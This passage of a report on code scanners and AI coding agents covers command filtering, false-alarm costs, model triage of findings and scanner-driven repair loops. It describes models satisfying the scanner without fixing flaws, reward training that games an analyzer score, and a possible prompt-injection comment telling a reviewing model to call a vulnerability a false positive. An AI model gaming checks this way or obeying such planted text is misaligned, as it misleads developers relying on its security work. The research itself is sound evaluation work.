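CARE's results depend mostly on its scores for the kind of program and the files involved. Without the program score, it blocked only 42% of the dangerous commands, and without the file score, it blocked 53%. Removing the structure score made little difference, as CARE still blocked 73%. This fits the idea that judging harm is a different task from finding mistakes in code.

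The language model added less. CARE used it on 23 of the 549 commands, where it corrected three false alarms, all about copying files between computers, but caught no additional dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three corrections are too few to be statistically significant.

CARE did worse on dangerous commands from other sources. Its published scores imply that it blocked 59% of the examples from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and 54% of those from Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits. It also blocked 13% of the safe commands in the GTFOBins test and 8% in the Exploit-DB test. The 22 text patterns did better on the Exploit-DB set, blocking 70% of the dangerous commands and fewer than 2% of the safe ones.

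Some of those false alarms come from the choice of safe commands. Nearly a third of the commands in the collection they came from are harmless but look dangerous, such as one that deletes old temporary files. But Liu and colleagues removed every command that uses `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights. Agents may need `sudo` for ordinary work such as installing software, so the false alarm rate in practice could be higher or lower than in these tests.

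Another test used 600 commands that a model wrote in response to requests for attacks. Without a check, 74.8% of them ran successfully in an isolated container. CARE reduced this to 52.5%, but its rules alone reduced it to 37.3%, because the language model in CARE allowed commands that the rules would have blocked. Qwen3-Coder-30B both wrote and checked the commands, which may have made it more likely to allow them. The test counted any command that ran successfully as harm, so these percentages are more useful for comparing checks than for estimating real damage.

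How many false alarms an agent's user would see depends on how rare dangerous commands are. Liu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous:

- CARE blocks about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and misses 24.
- It also blocks about 90 safe commands, so fewer than half of the blocked commands are dangerous.
- Among the commands it allows, about 0.24% are dangerous, compared with 1% before the check.

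With the error rates from the GTFOBins and Exploit-DB tests, CARE would block only 54 to 59 of the 100 dangerous commands, along with roughly 800 to 1,300 safe ones. It would interrupt an agent at least once in every 12 commands, and more than 90% of those interruptions would be false alarms. With the main test's error rates, CARE would be a useful filter, interrupting the agent about once in every 60 commands.

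Liu and colleagues describe CARE as partial protection, to be used with a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. CARE checks each command separately, so it doesn't assess the combined effect of a series of commands. It also doesn't receive the user's request, so it would check the same command whether Maria had asked the agent to delete her photos or had only asked for more disk space.

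## What false alarms cost and how they can be reduced

Most false alarms come from rules that work as written. The code contains the pattern or data flow that the rule describes, but something the rule doesn't account for makes it harmless. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) sorted these reasons by hand. They ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a publicly known vulnerability, and reviewed 50 false alarms from each of the ten rules that raised the most.

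| Why the code is safe | Share of 500 false alarms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It checks or limits the value first | 36.6% | A name from a web request reaches a delete command, but only if it matches a registered dataset |
| Attackers can't reach it | 29.4% | An offline evaluation tool builds a database query by joining strings |
| Only trusted people control the value or see the output | 27.6% | Only an administrator can choose the name of a copied file |
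| It releases a lock that the rule treats as still held | 5.0% | The release is in a block that runs even after an error |
| The final operation isn't dangerous | 1.4% | Data goes to an internal stream, not to a web page |

These shares describe a typical rule more than a typical finding, because every rule contributed the same number even though the log injection rule alone raised 60% of the ten rules' false alarms. Some labels also depend on who counts as an attacker. A company that gives its customers administrator accounts might consider the file-copying example a real vulnerability.

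Generated code can also trigger false alarms when the task requires a pattern that a rule flags. BaxBench, for example, required models to make their servers listen on every network address.

More precise analysis would remove some false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a Java program that stores a visitor's text under one key of a lookup table, then reads a fixed string from another key and uses that string in a command. CodeQL and Semgrep report command injection because they don't track the two keys separately. Other false alarms would remain however precise the analysis, because the code may not show that a script runs only on one engineer's laptop.

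### How review time grows with the amount of code

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied false alarms at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent's own scanner checks every change to its advertising software. Of 433 findings with a confirmed verdict, 76% were false. In interviews, five employees put the average review at about ten minutes. If the first reviewer calls a finding false, a second person checks it, so a false alarm can take 20 minutes. The findings concern bugs such as dividing by zero, so reviews of security findings may be longer or shorter.

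Suppose a team's scanner reports one finding for every ten changes, 24% of the findings are real, and each finding takes 15 minutes to review. The team then starts using coding agents, and the number of changes grows from 500 to 2,000 a week.

| | 500 changes a week | 2,000 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 50 | 200 |
| Real vulnerabilities among them | 12 | 48 |
| False alarms | 38 | 152 |
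| Hours of review | 12.5 | 50 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 9.5 | 38 |

The scanner is as precise as before, but reviewing its findings now takes more than one person's working week. If the team can spare only 20 hours, it reviews 80 findings and leaves 120 unread, including about 29 real vulnerabilities.

If the scanner catches 60% of vulnerabilities, then the 2,000 changes contained 80, and the team learns of about 19 of them, so recall in practice is 24%. Halving the false alarms would raise the 19 to about 31 without changing the scanner's own recall.

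Teams also respond to false alarms in ways that hide findings. *QASecClaw* (2026) cites earlier research which found that developers often avoid tools whose warnings are too noisy or hard to act on. A team that keeps its scanner may instead raise the severity threshold. Showing only Bandit's High findings removes many false alarms but also removes every warning about `eval`, which Bandit rates Medium.

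Programmers can also add a comment that silences a single finding. Xiong and Zhang cite research in which 50.8% of such comments no longer silenced anything because the code had changed. A leftover comment can still hide a real vulnerability that someone adds there later.

According to earlier research that Sajadi and colleagues cite, most developers want no more than 15% to 20% of a tool's findings to be false. Google's engineers described a stricter standard in 2018. They kept a check in code review only if developers left fewer than 10% of its findings unaddressed, so a correct warning that nobody acted on also counted against it.

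Such standards are hard to meet when few programs are insecure. If 30% of programs are insecure, a scanner that catches 60% of them can wrongly flag about 6% of the secure ones and still keep false alarms to 20% of its findings. If only 5% are insecure, the same scanner can wrongly flag just 0.8% of the secure ones. Among the GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled, Semgrep wrongly flagged about 32% of the secure ones.

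### Running fewer rules

The simplest remedy is to switch off the noisiest rules, which looks very effective in the Java data. Only two of the ten rules, those for path traversal and cross-site scripting, detected any of the known vulnerabilities, so switching off the other eight would remove 90% of the false alarms without losing any of those detections.

That result can't show what a team would lose without six of the eight rules, because the collection contained no known vulnerabilities of the types they detect. The other two rules would still raise 1,925 false alarms, and they caught only 7 of the 76 known vulnerabilities of their types. The count of false alarms is also uncertain. Apart from the 500 that people reviewed, it includes every finding unrelated to a project's known vulnerability, and some of those findings may be real vulnerabilities.

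A scanner with few rules isn't necessarily precise. Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 52% of them vulnerable. Joern, which has few default rules for Java, flagged only 96 of the 1,325 safe programs, while CodeQL flagged 904. But Joern caught 8.2% of the vulnerable programs, compared with CodeQL's 97%. Only 55% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, so picking programs at random would have been almost as precise.

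A team can also keep a rule and add the safeguards it lacks. Sajadi and colleagues wrote such additions for all the causes of false alarms they identified. For example, their revised rule on unreleased locks ignores a lock if the code releases it in a `finally` block, which Java runs even after an error.

The additions removed 409 of the 500 false alarms that Sajadi and colleagues had reviewed, but only 15.8% of the results in the wider collection. Many of the additions depend on details of one project, such as the names of its permission-checking functions. The additions also removed 7 of 56 correct results, partly because one of them skips tests and example code.

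Coding agents can do some of this work for each new project. Sajadi and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code 50 other false alarms and asked them to change the rules so that the alarms disappeared. The two agents did this without losing a known vulnerability 56% and 62% of the time when they had the earlier additions as templates, compared with 28% for both when they didn't. An engineer can read the changed rule and reuse it in every later scan without paying for a model.

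### Counting only what two scanners report

Another way to reduce false alarms is to accept a finding only when several scanners agree. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used this method in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* to compare code written by a model with code written by people. They took more than 21,000 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects in the SWE-bench collection. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 each issue along with the files that a developer had changed to resolve it, and asked the model to write new versions of those files.

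Sajadi and colleagues then ran Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL on the files before and after each change. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of the three scanners detected it in the same file.

| New findings | Llama 3.3 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 323 | 9 |
| Bandit | 1,055 | 1,348 |
| CodeQL | 62 | 41 |
| All three added together | 1,440 | 1,398 |
| After the vote | 185 | 20 |

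They conclude that the model introduced nearly nine times as many vulnerabilities as the developers. However, the model's figure of 185 is a count of files, and the developers' 20 vulnerabilities were in 17 files, so the ratio of affected files is about eleven.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the vote. Without it, the totals are almost equal, and the developers' code would look worse on Bandit's results alone. Nobody labelled the patches independently, so the study can't show how many of the 185 files contain a real vulnerability or how many vulnerabilities the vote discarded. Sajadi and colleagues acknowledge accepting lower recall in the hope of better precision.

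A vote is most useful when the scanners make different mistakes. CodeQL had only 62 findings in Llama's patches, so at least 123 of the 185 files must have passed the vote with only Semgrep and Bandit flagging them. These two scanners are not fully independent. Semgrep's rule for `shell=True`, for example, is based on Bandit's, so both can flag the same harmless command for the same reason.

Different scanners can share many of their false alarms. In the OWASP Benchmark, 1,303 safe programs were flagged by at least one scanner, and 710 of those were flagged by CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube alike. Requiring all three to agree would still have left more than half of the 1,303 wrongly flagged. The benchmark exaggerates the problem, because many of its safe programs closely resemble vulnerable ones.

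Agreement also doesn't help when code is harmless because of where it runs. When Sajadi and colleagues applied the vote to patches from the coding agent OpenHands, it flagged 195 files. Twelve of them were test code, and 35 were scripts that the agent had written to reproduce a bug, which a project wouldn't normally include in its finished software. Three issues accounted for 124 of the other 148 files, and the agent's patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

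Recall drops sharply when scanners must agree. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, requiring agreement between Semgrep and CodeQL left only 30% of the vulnerable programs flagged. Cankurt (2026) found a similar drop in *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, which he published on his own website without peer review. He ran five scanners on 534 Python and JavaScript programs from six models and confirmed 175 of the 1,173 findings as real. Of those 175, 137 were each reported by only one scanner, so requiring at least two to agree would have kept just 38, or 22%. Some of the scanners cover only one of the two languages, so only three or four could check any given program.

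### Letting a model dismiss findings

The widely repeated figure that a language model can cut Semgrep's false positives by 91% comes from Agrawal and Ahi's *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025). They combined Semgrep with a small Llama model they had trained on known vulnerabilities, and tested the combination on 25 open-source projects with about 250,000 lines of code. Semgrep alone reported 350 findings, of which 225 were false. The combined system reported 190, of which 20 were false.

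Besides filtering Semgrep's findings, the model must have added at least 45 real vulnerabilities, since Semgrep had found 125 and the combined system found 170.

Agrawal and Ahi report a recall of 100%, measured against a list of 170 vulnerabilities that they compiled from expert analysis and public reports. The system also found exactly 170. It may have found everything on an independent list, but the list could also contain little beyond the system's own correct findings. In that case, the 100% would not show how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

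Xiong and Zhang ran a larger test that also counted real vulnerabilities wrongly dismissed. An agent received the scanners' warnings about a program, could open other files, and had to decide whether the vulnerability was real. The most effective combination on the OWASP Benchmark was SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4. It correctly dismissed the warnings for all but about 80 of the 1,303 safe programs, but it also wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 vulnerable programs. Across both groups, about a fifth of the programs it dismissed were vulnerable.

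Its mistakes depended strongly on the type of weakness:

| Weakness | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

Xiong and Zhang say the agent may dismiss such warnings as advice on good practice, or assume a safeguard that doesn't exist. If the pattern holds in real projects, a team could let a model dismiss injection findings and have people review those about cryptography and settings.

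Results on real projects varied much more. Xiong and Zhang tried several agents and models on 50 CodeQL findings from Java projects, 31 of them false. The counts below come from their published percentages, and the totals differ slightly because some runs didn't finish.

| Model and agent | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
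| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed the most false alarms, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities, which a study that measured only false alarms would not have shown. The sample is small, and one person labelled most of it. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

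In a further test on 50 findings from recent C and C++ code, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 real problems. Some of these findings were about minor issues such as unused variables, so the result is weaker evidence about serious vulnerabilities.

In the same test, Claude removed 8 of the 22 false alarms when given a single prompt. Adding every file the agent had opened to that prompt didn't increase the number, so the agent's advantage seems to come from investigating in steps, not just from having more code to read.

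At Tencent, Du and colleagues also found that results depend on how the model is used. Asked directly to judge the warnings, GPT-4o removed 45% of the false alarms but also dismissed about a third of the real bugs. The researchers then tried LLM4PFA, which uses static analysis to work out the conditions for reaching the reported bug and has a model judge whether those conditions can all be true at once. With this method, GPT-4o removed about 321 of the 328 false alarms and dismissed 26 of the 105 real bugs. Claude Opus 4 removed about 308 false alarms and dismissed 13 real bugs.

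Choosing GPT-4o would therefore spare reviewers another 13 false alarms, or about three hours' work at 15 minutes each, but miss 13 more real bugs. Fees hardly affect this choice, since GPT-4o costs about 2 cents per finding and Claude about 12 cents. *ZeroFalse* (2025) reports that smaller, cheaper models miss more of the real vulnerabilities.

Misleading input can also make a model's verdict wrong. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that models reviewing C and C++ code accepted false assurances of safety more readily than false alarms. Agrawal and Ahi warn that an attacker could put a comment in the code telling the model to call a serious vulnerability a false positive.

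A team can estimate how many real vulnerabilities its model dismisses by reviewing a random sample of the dismissed findings. If none of 60 sampled findings are real, probably fewer than 5% of all dismissed findings are. Reviewing 60 findings at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours, less than half the time the team in the earlier example would spend on false alarms in a week.

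## What happens when the model is shown the findings

Often nobody reviews a finding before the model that wrote the code tries to repair it. Scanners increasingly run in a loop with four steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A scanner checks it.
3. If there are findings, the model receives them and writes a new version.
4. The loop repeats until the scanner reports nothing or the allowed rounds run out.

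GitHub and Semgrep already return findings to coding agents in roughly this way. Lunghi and colleagues tested how often such loops produce programs that both work and are secure. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two Qwen2.5 models on BaxBench, SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy, and judged the programs with the benchmarks' own security checks, whose results had often differed from the scanners' flags.

### Repairing afterwards or interrupting the model

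In a method called FDSP, the model receives its finished program and Bandit's report. It explains the report, proposes several fixes and tries each one, until Bandit reports no problems. Lunghi and colleagues also ran a version that uses Semgrep. Their control was Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own program without a scanner. In PromSec, the prompt-rewriting technique that Dai and colleagues re-tested, the model never receives the report. Bandit's findings only guide the rewriting of the prompt and determine when it stops.

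They also tested two versions of their own harness, which interrupts the model as soon as Semgrep flags a line:

- With *Comment*, the model writes a short comment before each block of code to describe what comes next. After a finding, the harness deletes everything back to the last such comment before the flagged line. It then inserts Semgrep's message as another comment, and the model continues from there.
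- With *Steering*, the harness deletes only from the flagged line onwards and adds the finding to the end of the prompt. It also adds a recommendation for that rule, which GPT-5.2 wrote before the experiment. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

If Semgrep reports the same finding again under Steering, the model starts over from the first line, because an early choice, such as an imported package, may have caused the problem. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the program without interruption.

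### DeepSeek improved, but the Qwen models did not

RiskyPy should suit these methods best, because its designers chose tasks on which scanners report findings. These are DeepSeek's results on its 73 tasks, each done three times:

| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Works and has no findings | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
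| Self-Refine (no scanner) | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |

Without feedback, 115 of DeepSeek's 219 programs worked and were secure. That number rose to 145 with FDSP, 141 with Steering and 139 with Self-Refine, and all three gains were statistically significant. Steering reduced the number of working programs from 211 to 180, but raised the share of those that were secure from 55% to 78%.

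Self-Refine came within two programs of Steering without using a scanner, so much of the gain doesn't require one. The scanner mainly saved tokens. Steering used about 760 output tokens per program, compared with about 8,100 for Self-Refine. The difference in total tokens is probably larger, because these figures leave out input tokens and the repair loops resend the whole program to the model every round.

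Steering reduced token use more than it reduced running time. DeepSeek normally wrote a RiskyPy program in two seconds. With Steering, it took almost ten times as long because Steering scanned every line and restarted the request after each finding. FDSP was slightly faster than Steering.

Some of Steering's gain may also come from the advice that GPT-5.2 wrote. Comment gave DeepSeek only Semgrep's message, and the share of working, secure programs fell, though not significantly. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra advice makes it harder to isolate the scanner's effect.

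Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs judged secure from 42% to 57%, but the share that worked fell from 83% to 63%. As a result, the share that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 35% to 31%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B followed the same pattern, so a fivefold increase in size made little difference. DeepSeek is larger, newer and from another company, so the study can't show which difference explains its better results.

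On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged so little that the model rarely received any feedback. Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure from 31.4% to 34.8%, though the increase could be due to chance. On BaxBench, every significant change in that share was a decrease.

### Replacing the XML parser

The repair itself explains some of the differences. Semgrep's `use-defused-xml` rule flags Python's standard XML modules because a malicious document can exploit them, for example by expanding from a few lines into an enormous amount of text. The fix is usually to import a safer module with the same main functions:

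```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET   # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET  # no finding
```

Code that only reads XML can usually stay as it is. Removing `eval` takes more work, because the model has to write other code that does the same job. The table shows Steering's results for four rules. Each case is one program that a rule interrupted at least once, and "solved" means an insecure program became secure and still worked.

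| Semgrep rule | Usual repair | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `use-defused-xml` | Import another module | 30 solved, 2 broken, of 99 | 9 solved, 6 broken, of 99 |
| `eval-detected` | Write a replacement for `eval` | 21 solved, 0 broken, of 33 | 2 solved, 23 broken, of 63 |
| `subprocess-shell-true` | Turn the command into a list of arguments | 4 solved, 5 broken, of 45 | 1 solved, 3 broken, of 48 |
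| `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` | None, since the task requires the setting | 0 solved, 18 broken, of 78 | 0 solved, 13 broken, of 82 |

The XML rule is the only one for which Steering solved more cases than it broke with more than one model. The repair is easy, but the smaller Qwen model solved none of its 33 cases and broke two. Severity was a poor guide to which findings were useful. Semgrep gives the XML and `shell=True` rules the same severity, but Steering broke more programs than it solved with the `shell=True` rule for all three models.

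These counts leave out some of the damage. Lunghi and colleagues label a case "did nothing" if the original program was already secure or the finding is still there at the end, even if Steering broke the program. DeepSeek lost about 31 working programs on RiskyPy, but only 14 of its cases across all benchmarks count as broken, excluding the network rule. Many of the remaining losses were probably secure programs that Semgrep had wrongly flagged. In a project where most code is secure, breaking such programs may be the most common kind of damage.

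### A server that nobody could reach

The clearest failures came from the Semgrep rule against listening on `0.0.0.0`, the address that BaxBench requires. Models typically responded like this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # required, but flagged
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # no finding, but unreachable
```

With the second address, the server accepts connections only from inside the container. In 83 cases, this rule interrupted the writing of a program that had worked without feedback, and the models removed the required setting in 79 of them. Two of the three models never kept the setting, although the prompt had told them to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task.

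With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and resisted the exploits fell from 39% to 29%. The share that exploits could break also fell, from 32% to 22%, but this doesn't by itself show that the applications were safer, because exploits also fail when they can't reach the server.

FDSP with Bandit broke even more applications by changing the address. Only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications still worked, and none of those from the Qwen models did. With Comment, 68% of DeepSeek's applications worked and Semgrep still flagged 35% of them, so the model seems to have usually kept the address. Comment gives the model a warning but no recommended change, which may make the warning easier to ignore. Lunghi and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

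Models don't act on every wrong finding, even with Steering. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that a program determines at runtime, but many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53% of those cases.

*SecReason* (2026) tested how models respond to false findings, using 15 tasks whose solutions contained no vulnerability. One rule flagged every use of Python's `hashlib` in a task that required hashing. Repairing the finished code to satisfy such rules often broke it. SecReason's own method, which gives the model the warning while it is still planning, did the least harm. In 45% of 93 runs, the model explicitly rejected the warning as wrong. Those runs covered only five tasks, but they suggest that models handle findings better when they can compare them with their plans.

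Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out findings that contradict the task before showing the rest to the model, because telling the model to ignore such findings isn't enough. They also suggest letting the model either fix a finding or explain why the task requires the flagged code. Someone would still need to check the explanations, since models can dismiss real vulnerabilities.

### Fewer findings without more security

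On RiskyPy, four feedback methods (Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP) were each tested with three models. In all 12 comparisons, feedback significantly raised the share of programs that worked and had no scanner findings, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to the independent judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2 of the 12, both with DeepSeek. It fell in seven others, although none of those drops was significant.

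A scanner's results can improve in two main ways without the code becoming more secure. The model may rewrite code that was already secure, which removes a false alarm. This probably happened often, because the judge considered between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the scanners flagged on RiskyPy to be secure. The model may also remove the flagged pattern but leave the program insecure, which happened in 9% to 12% of the RiskyPy cases with Steering. Some of those programs may have had a different weakness that the scanner never reported.

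Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. A scanner's finding is evidence of insecurity partly because the person or model writing the code wasn't trying to avoid it. A repair loop generates new versions until one has no findings, whether or not the flaw is fixed. Results from a scanner built to catch accidental flaws are also weak evidence about the security of code deliberately written to avoid detection.

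After a successful repair loop, almost every program passes the scan, so scanning again with the same rules can't distinguish secure programs from insecure ones. On BaxBench, FDSP with Semgrep removed every Semgrep finding from DeepSeek's applications. Of the applications that still worked, 44% were open to an exploit, compared with 41% before the repairs.

### The 2025 study that counted Bandit's findings

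In August 2025, Blyth and colleagues reported that scanner feedback improved the security of GPT-4o's code. They used 470 Python tasks and gave the model up to ten rounds to fix problems that Bandit and Pylint had reported. The share of programs with security findings fell from more than 40% to between 13% and 15%. They also cite an earlier result from work on FDSP, in which Bandit feedback reduced the share of GPT-4's programs that were insecure from 40.2% to 7.4%.

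In the study by Blyth and colleagues, Bandit both guided the repairs and measured the result. The drop shows that GPT-4o can remove Bandit findings, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the model fixed. One of their own examples shows the difference. A function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies, and Bandit flags the query as a possible SQL injection:

```python
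# before: flagged
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")

# after: no finding
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The new version uses the standard repair for SQL injection, which puts a question mark in place of a value. But SQLite, the database in this example, doesn't accept a question mark in place of a table name, so the query always fails. The function catches the error and returns nothing. This prevents injection, but the function can no longer count rows. A working repair would check the table name against a list of allowed names.

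Blyth and colleagues describe this finding as resolved. More than 60% of the programs failed their tests at the start, and when both the old and the new version fail, the loop keeps the one with the less serious findings.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose by about 10 percentage points, to 47% or 48%, so the loop didn't generally damage the code. But the model also received error messages from failed tests, which may explain much of that gain. More than half of the final programs still failed, so a perfect security score wouldn't have meant that most were usable. In 5% of rounds, the model's proposed change introduced new security findings.

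### When a scanner's feedback carried over

Scanner feedback can improve the code a model writes. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four kinds of feedback on the 119 tasks in CWEval and allowed up to five rounds of repair. They used the benchmark's own tests, which the model never saw, to check whether the final programs worked and were secure.

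| Feedback | Improvement by its own measure | Improvement on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL findings | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model's review of the code | 16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Security tests written by a model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| Attacks run by FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |

CodeQL's count slightly understated the improvement. The gain was only about eight programs, probably because CodeQL missed most of the weaknesses. CodeQL flagged about a third of the insecure cases in a separate test on CWEval.

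FALCON (Le et al.) has a model write attacks, runs them against the program, and checks the results, mostly with fixed rules. If an attack succeeds, the model receives the input that caused the problem and a record of the program's behavior. This is stronger evidence than a matching code pattern, and it led to many more successful repairs.

The Python results were less favorable to CodeQL. Of the 25 Python tasks, 16 had working, secure solutions at the start. CodeQL's feedback raised that to 19, a model's review to 22 and FALCON to 23. The review's success in Python fits DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, where self-critique also did well. The review failed overall because it made the C++ and Go programs worse.

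Training can optimize code for a scanner's score much more strongly than a few rounds of repair. Le and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models, basing half of the reward on functional tests and half on a static analyzer. The 3B model's reward kept rising, but its performance on hidden tests eventually fell. It ended with 39% of its programs working and secure, compared with 49% when FALCON replaced the analyzer. Using both raised the figure to 57%, so the analyzer was still useful when real attacks also helped set the reward. The study of Bash training that rewarded clean ShellCheck results did not use real attacks as a check.

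A scanner can also act only as a gate, rejecting any change that adds findings. Chen, Bian and colleagues (*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, 2026) asked GPT-5-Nano to revise programs ten times, for example to add features or make them faster. With Semgrep as the gate, no program ended with more serious Semgrep findings than it started with. But Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing the programs separately, found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of the revision series, compared with 12.5% without a gate.

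In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that checked user input. No Semgrep rule matched because the query was still safe from SQL injection, but the program had lost a protection.

Chen and colleagues conclude that passing the scan may have encouraged the model to make riskier changes, but their evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 96 series per method, which would make the difference 20 series against 12, and that could be chance. A gate using only functional tests did slightly worse, at 22.9%, while combining tests with Semgrep brought the rate back to 12.5%. The result does show that a program can lose protections over many revisions while its scan stays clean.

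### What would show whether frontier agents behave differently

Lunghi and colleagues tested models that wrote single files and couldn't run them. A current agent might change the server's address, find that the page no longer loads and change it back. It can also read the project's deployment files before it accepts a finding.

Frontier agents still leave many vulnerabilities in place. In *SecProbe* (2026), agents had to find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and none succeeded completely in more than 30% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 25% to 26%. Le and colleagues also added FALCON to three coding agents working on 186 tasks in real Python projects. With GPT-5.4, the average share of tasks that met the security standard rose from 20% to 25%. They didn't give these agents a scanner's findings, so the experiment didn't test how the agents would respond to them.

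A direct test would give several frontier agents the same repository tasks, the ability to run code and equal token budgets. Each agent would do every task under four conditions:

- with no feedback;
- with a general request to review its code for security;
- with a scanner's findings;
- with deliberately wrong findings about code that the task requires.

Functional tests would have to run the program as it will run in use, so that an unreachable server counts as broken. To assess security, researchers would test the code with exploits and have it reviewed by experts who don't know which condition produced it. Many of the tasks should have a usual solution that is already secure, because a false alarm on those can only do harm.

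How often an agent obeys wrong findings would be fairly easy to measure. If it removed required behavior in 10% of cases instead of 95%, about 50 tasks would show the difference clearly. Measuring the benefit of correct findings would take many more runs. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of programs that are both working and secure would take about 1,100 runs per condition, or somewhat fewer if the researchers compared results task by task.

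The most useful comparison would be between showing the agents the scanner's findings and asking them in general terms for a security review. If the findings didn't produce more programs that were both working and secure, the scanner would mainly save these agents tokens, as it did for DeepSeek.
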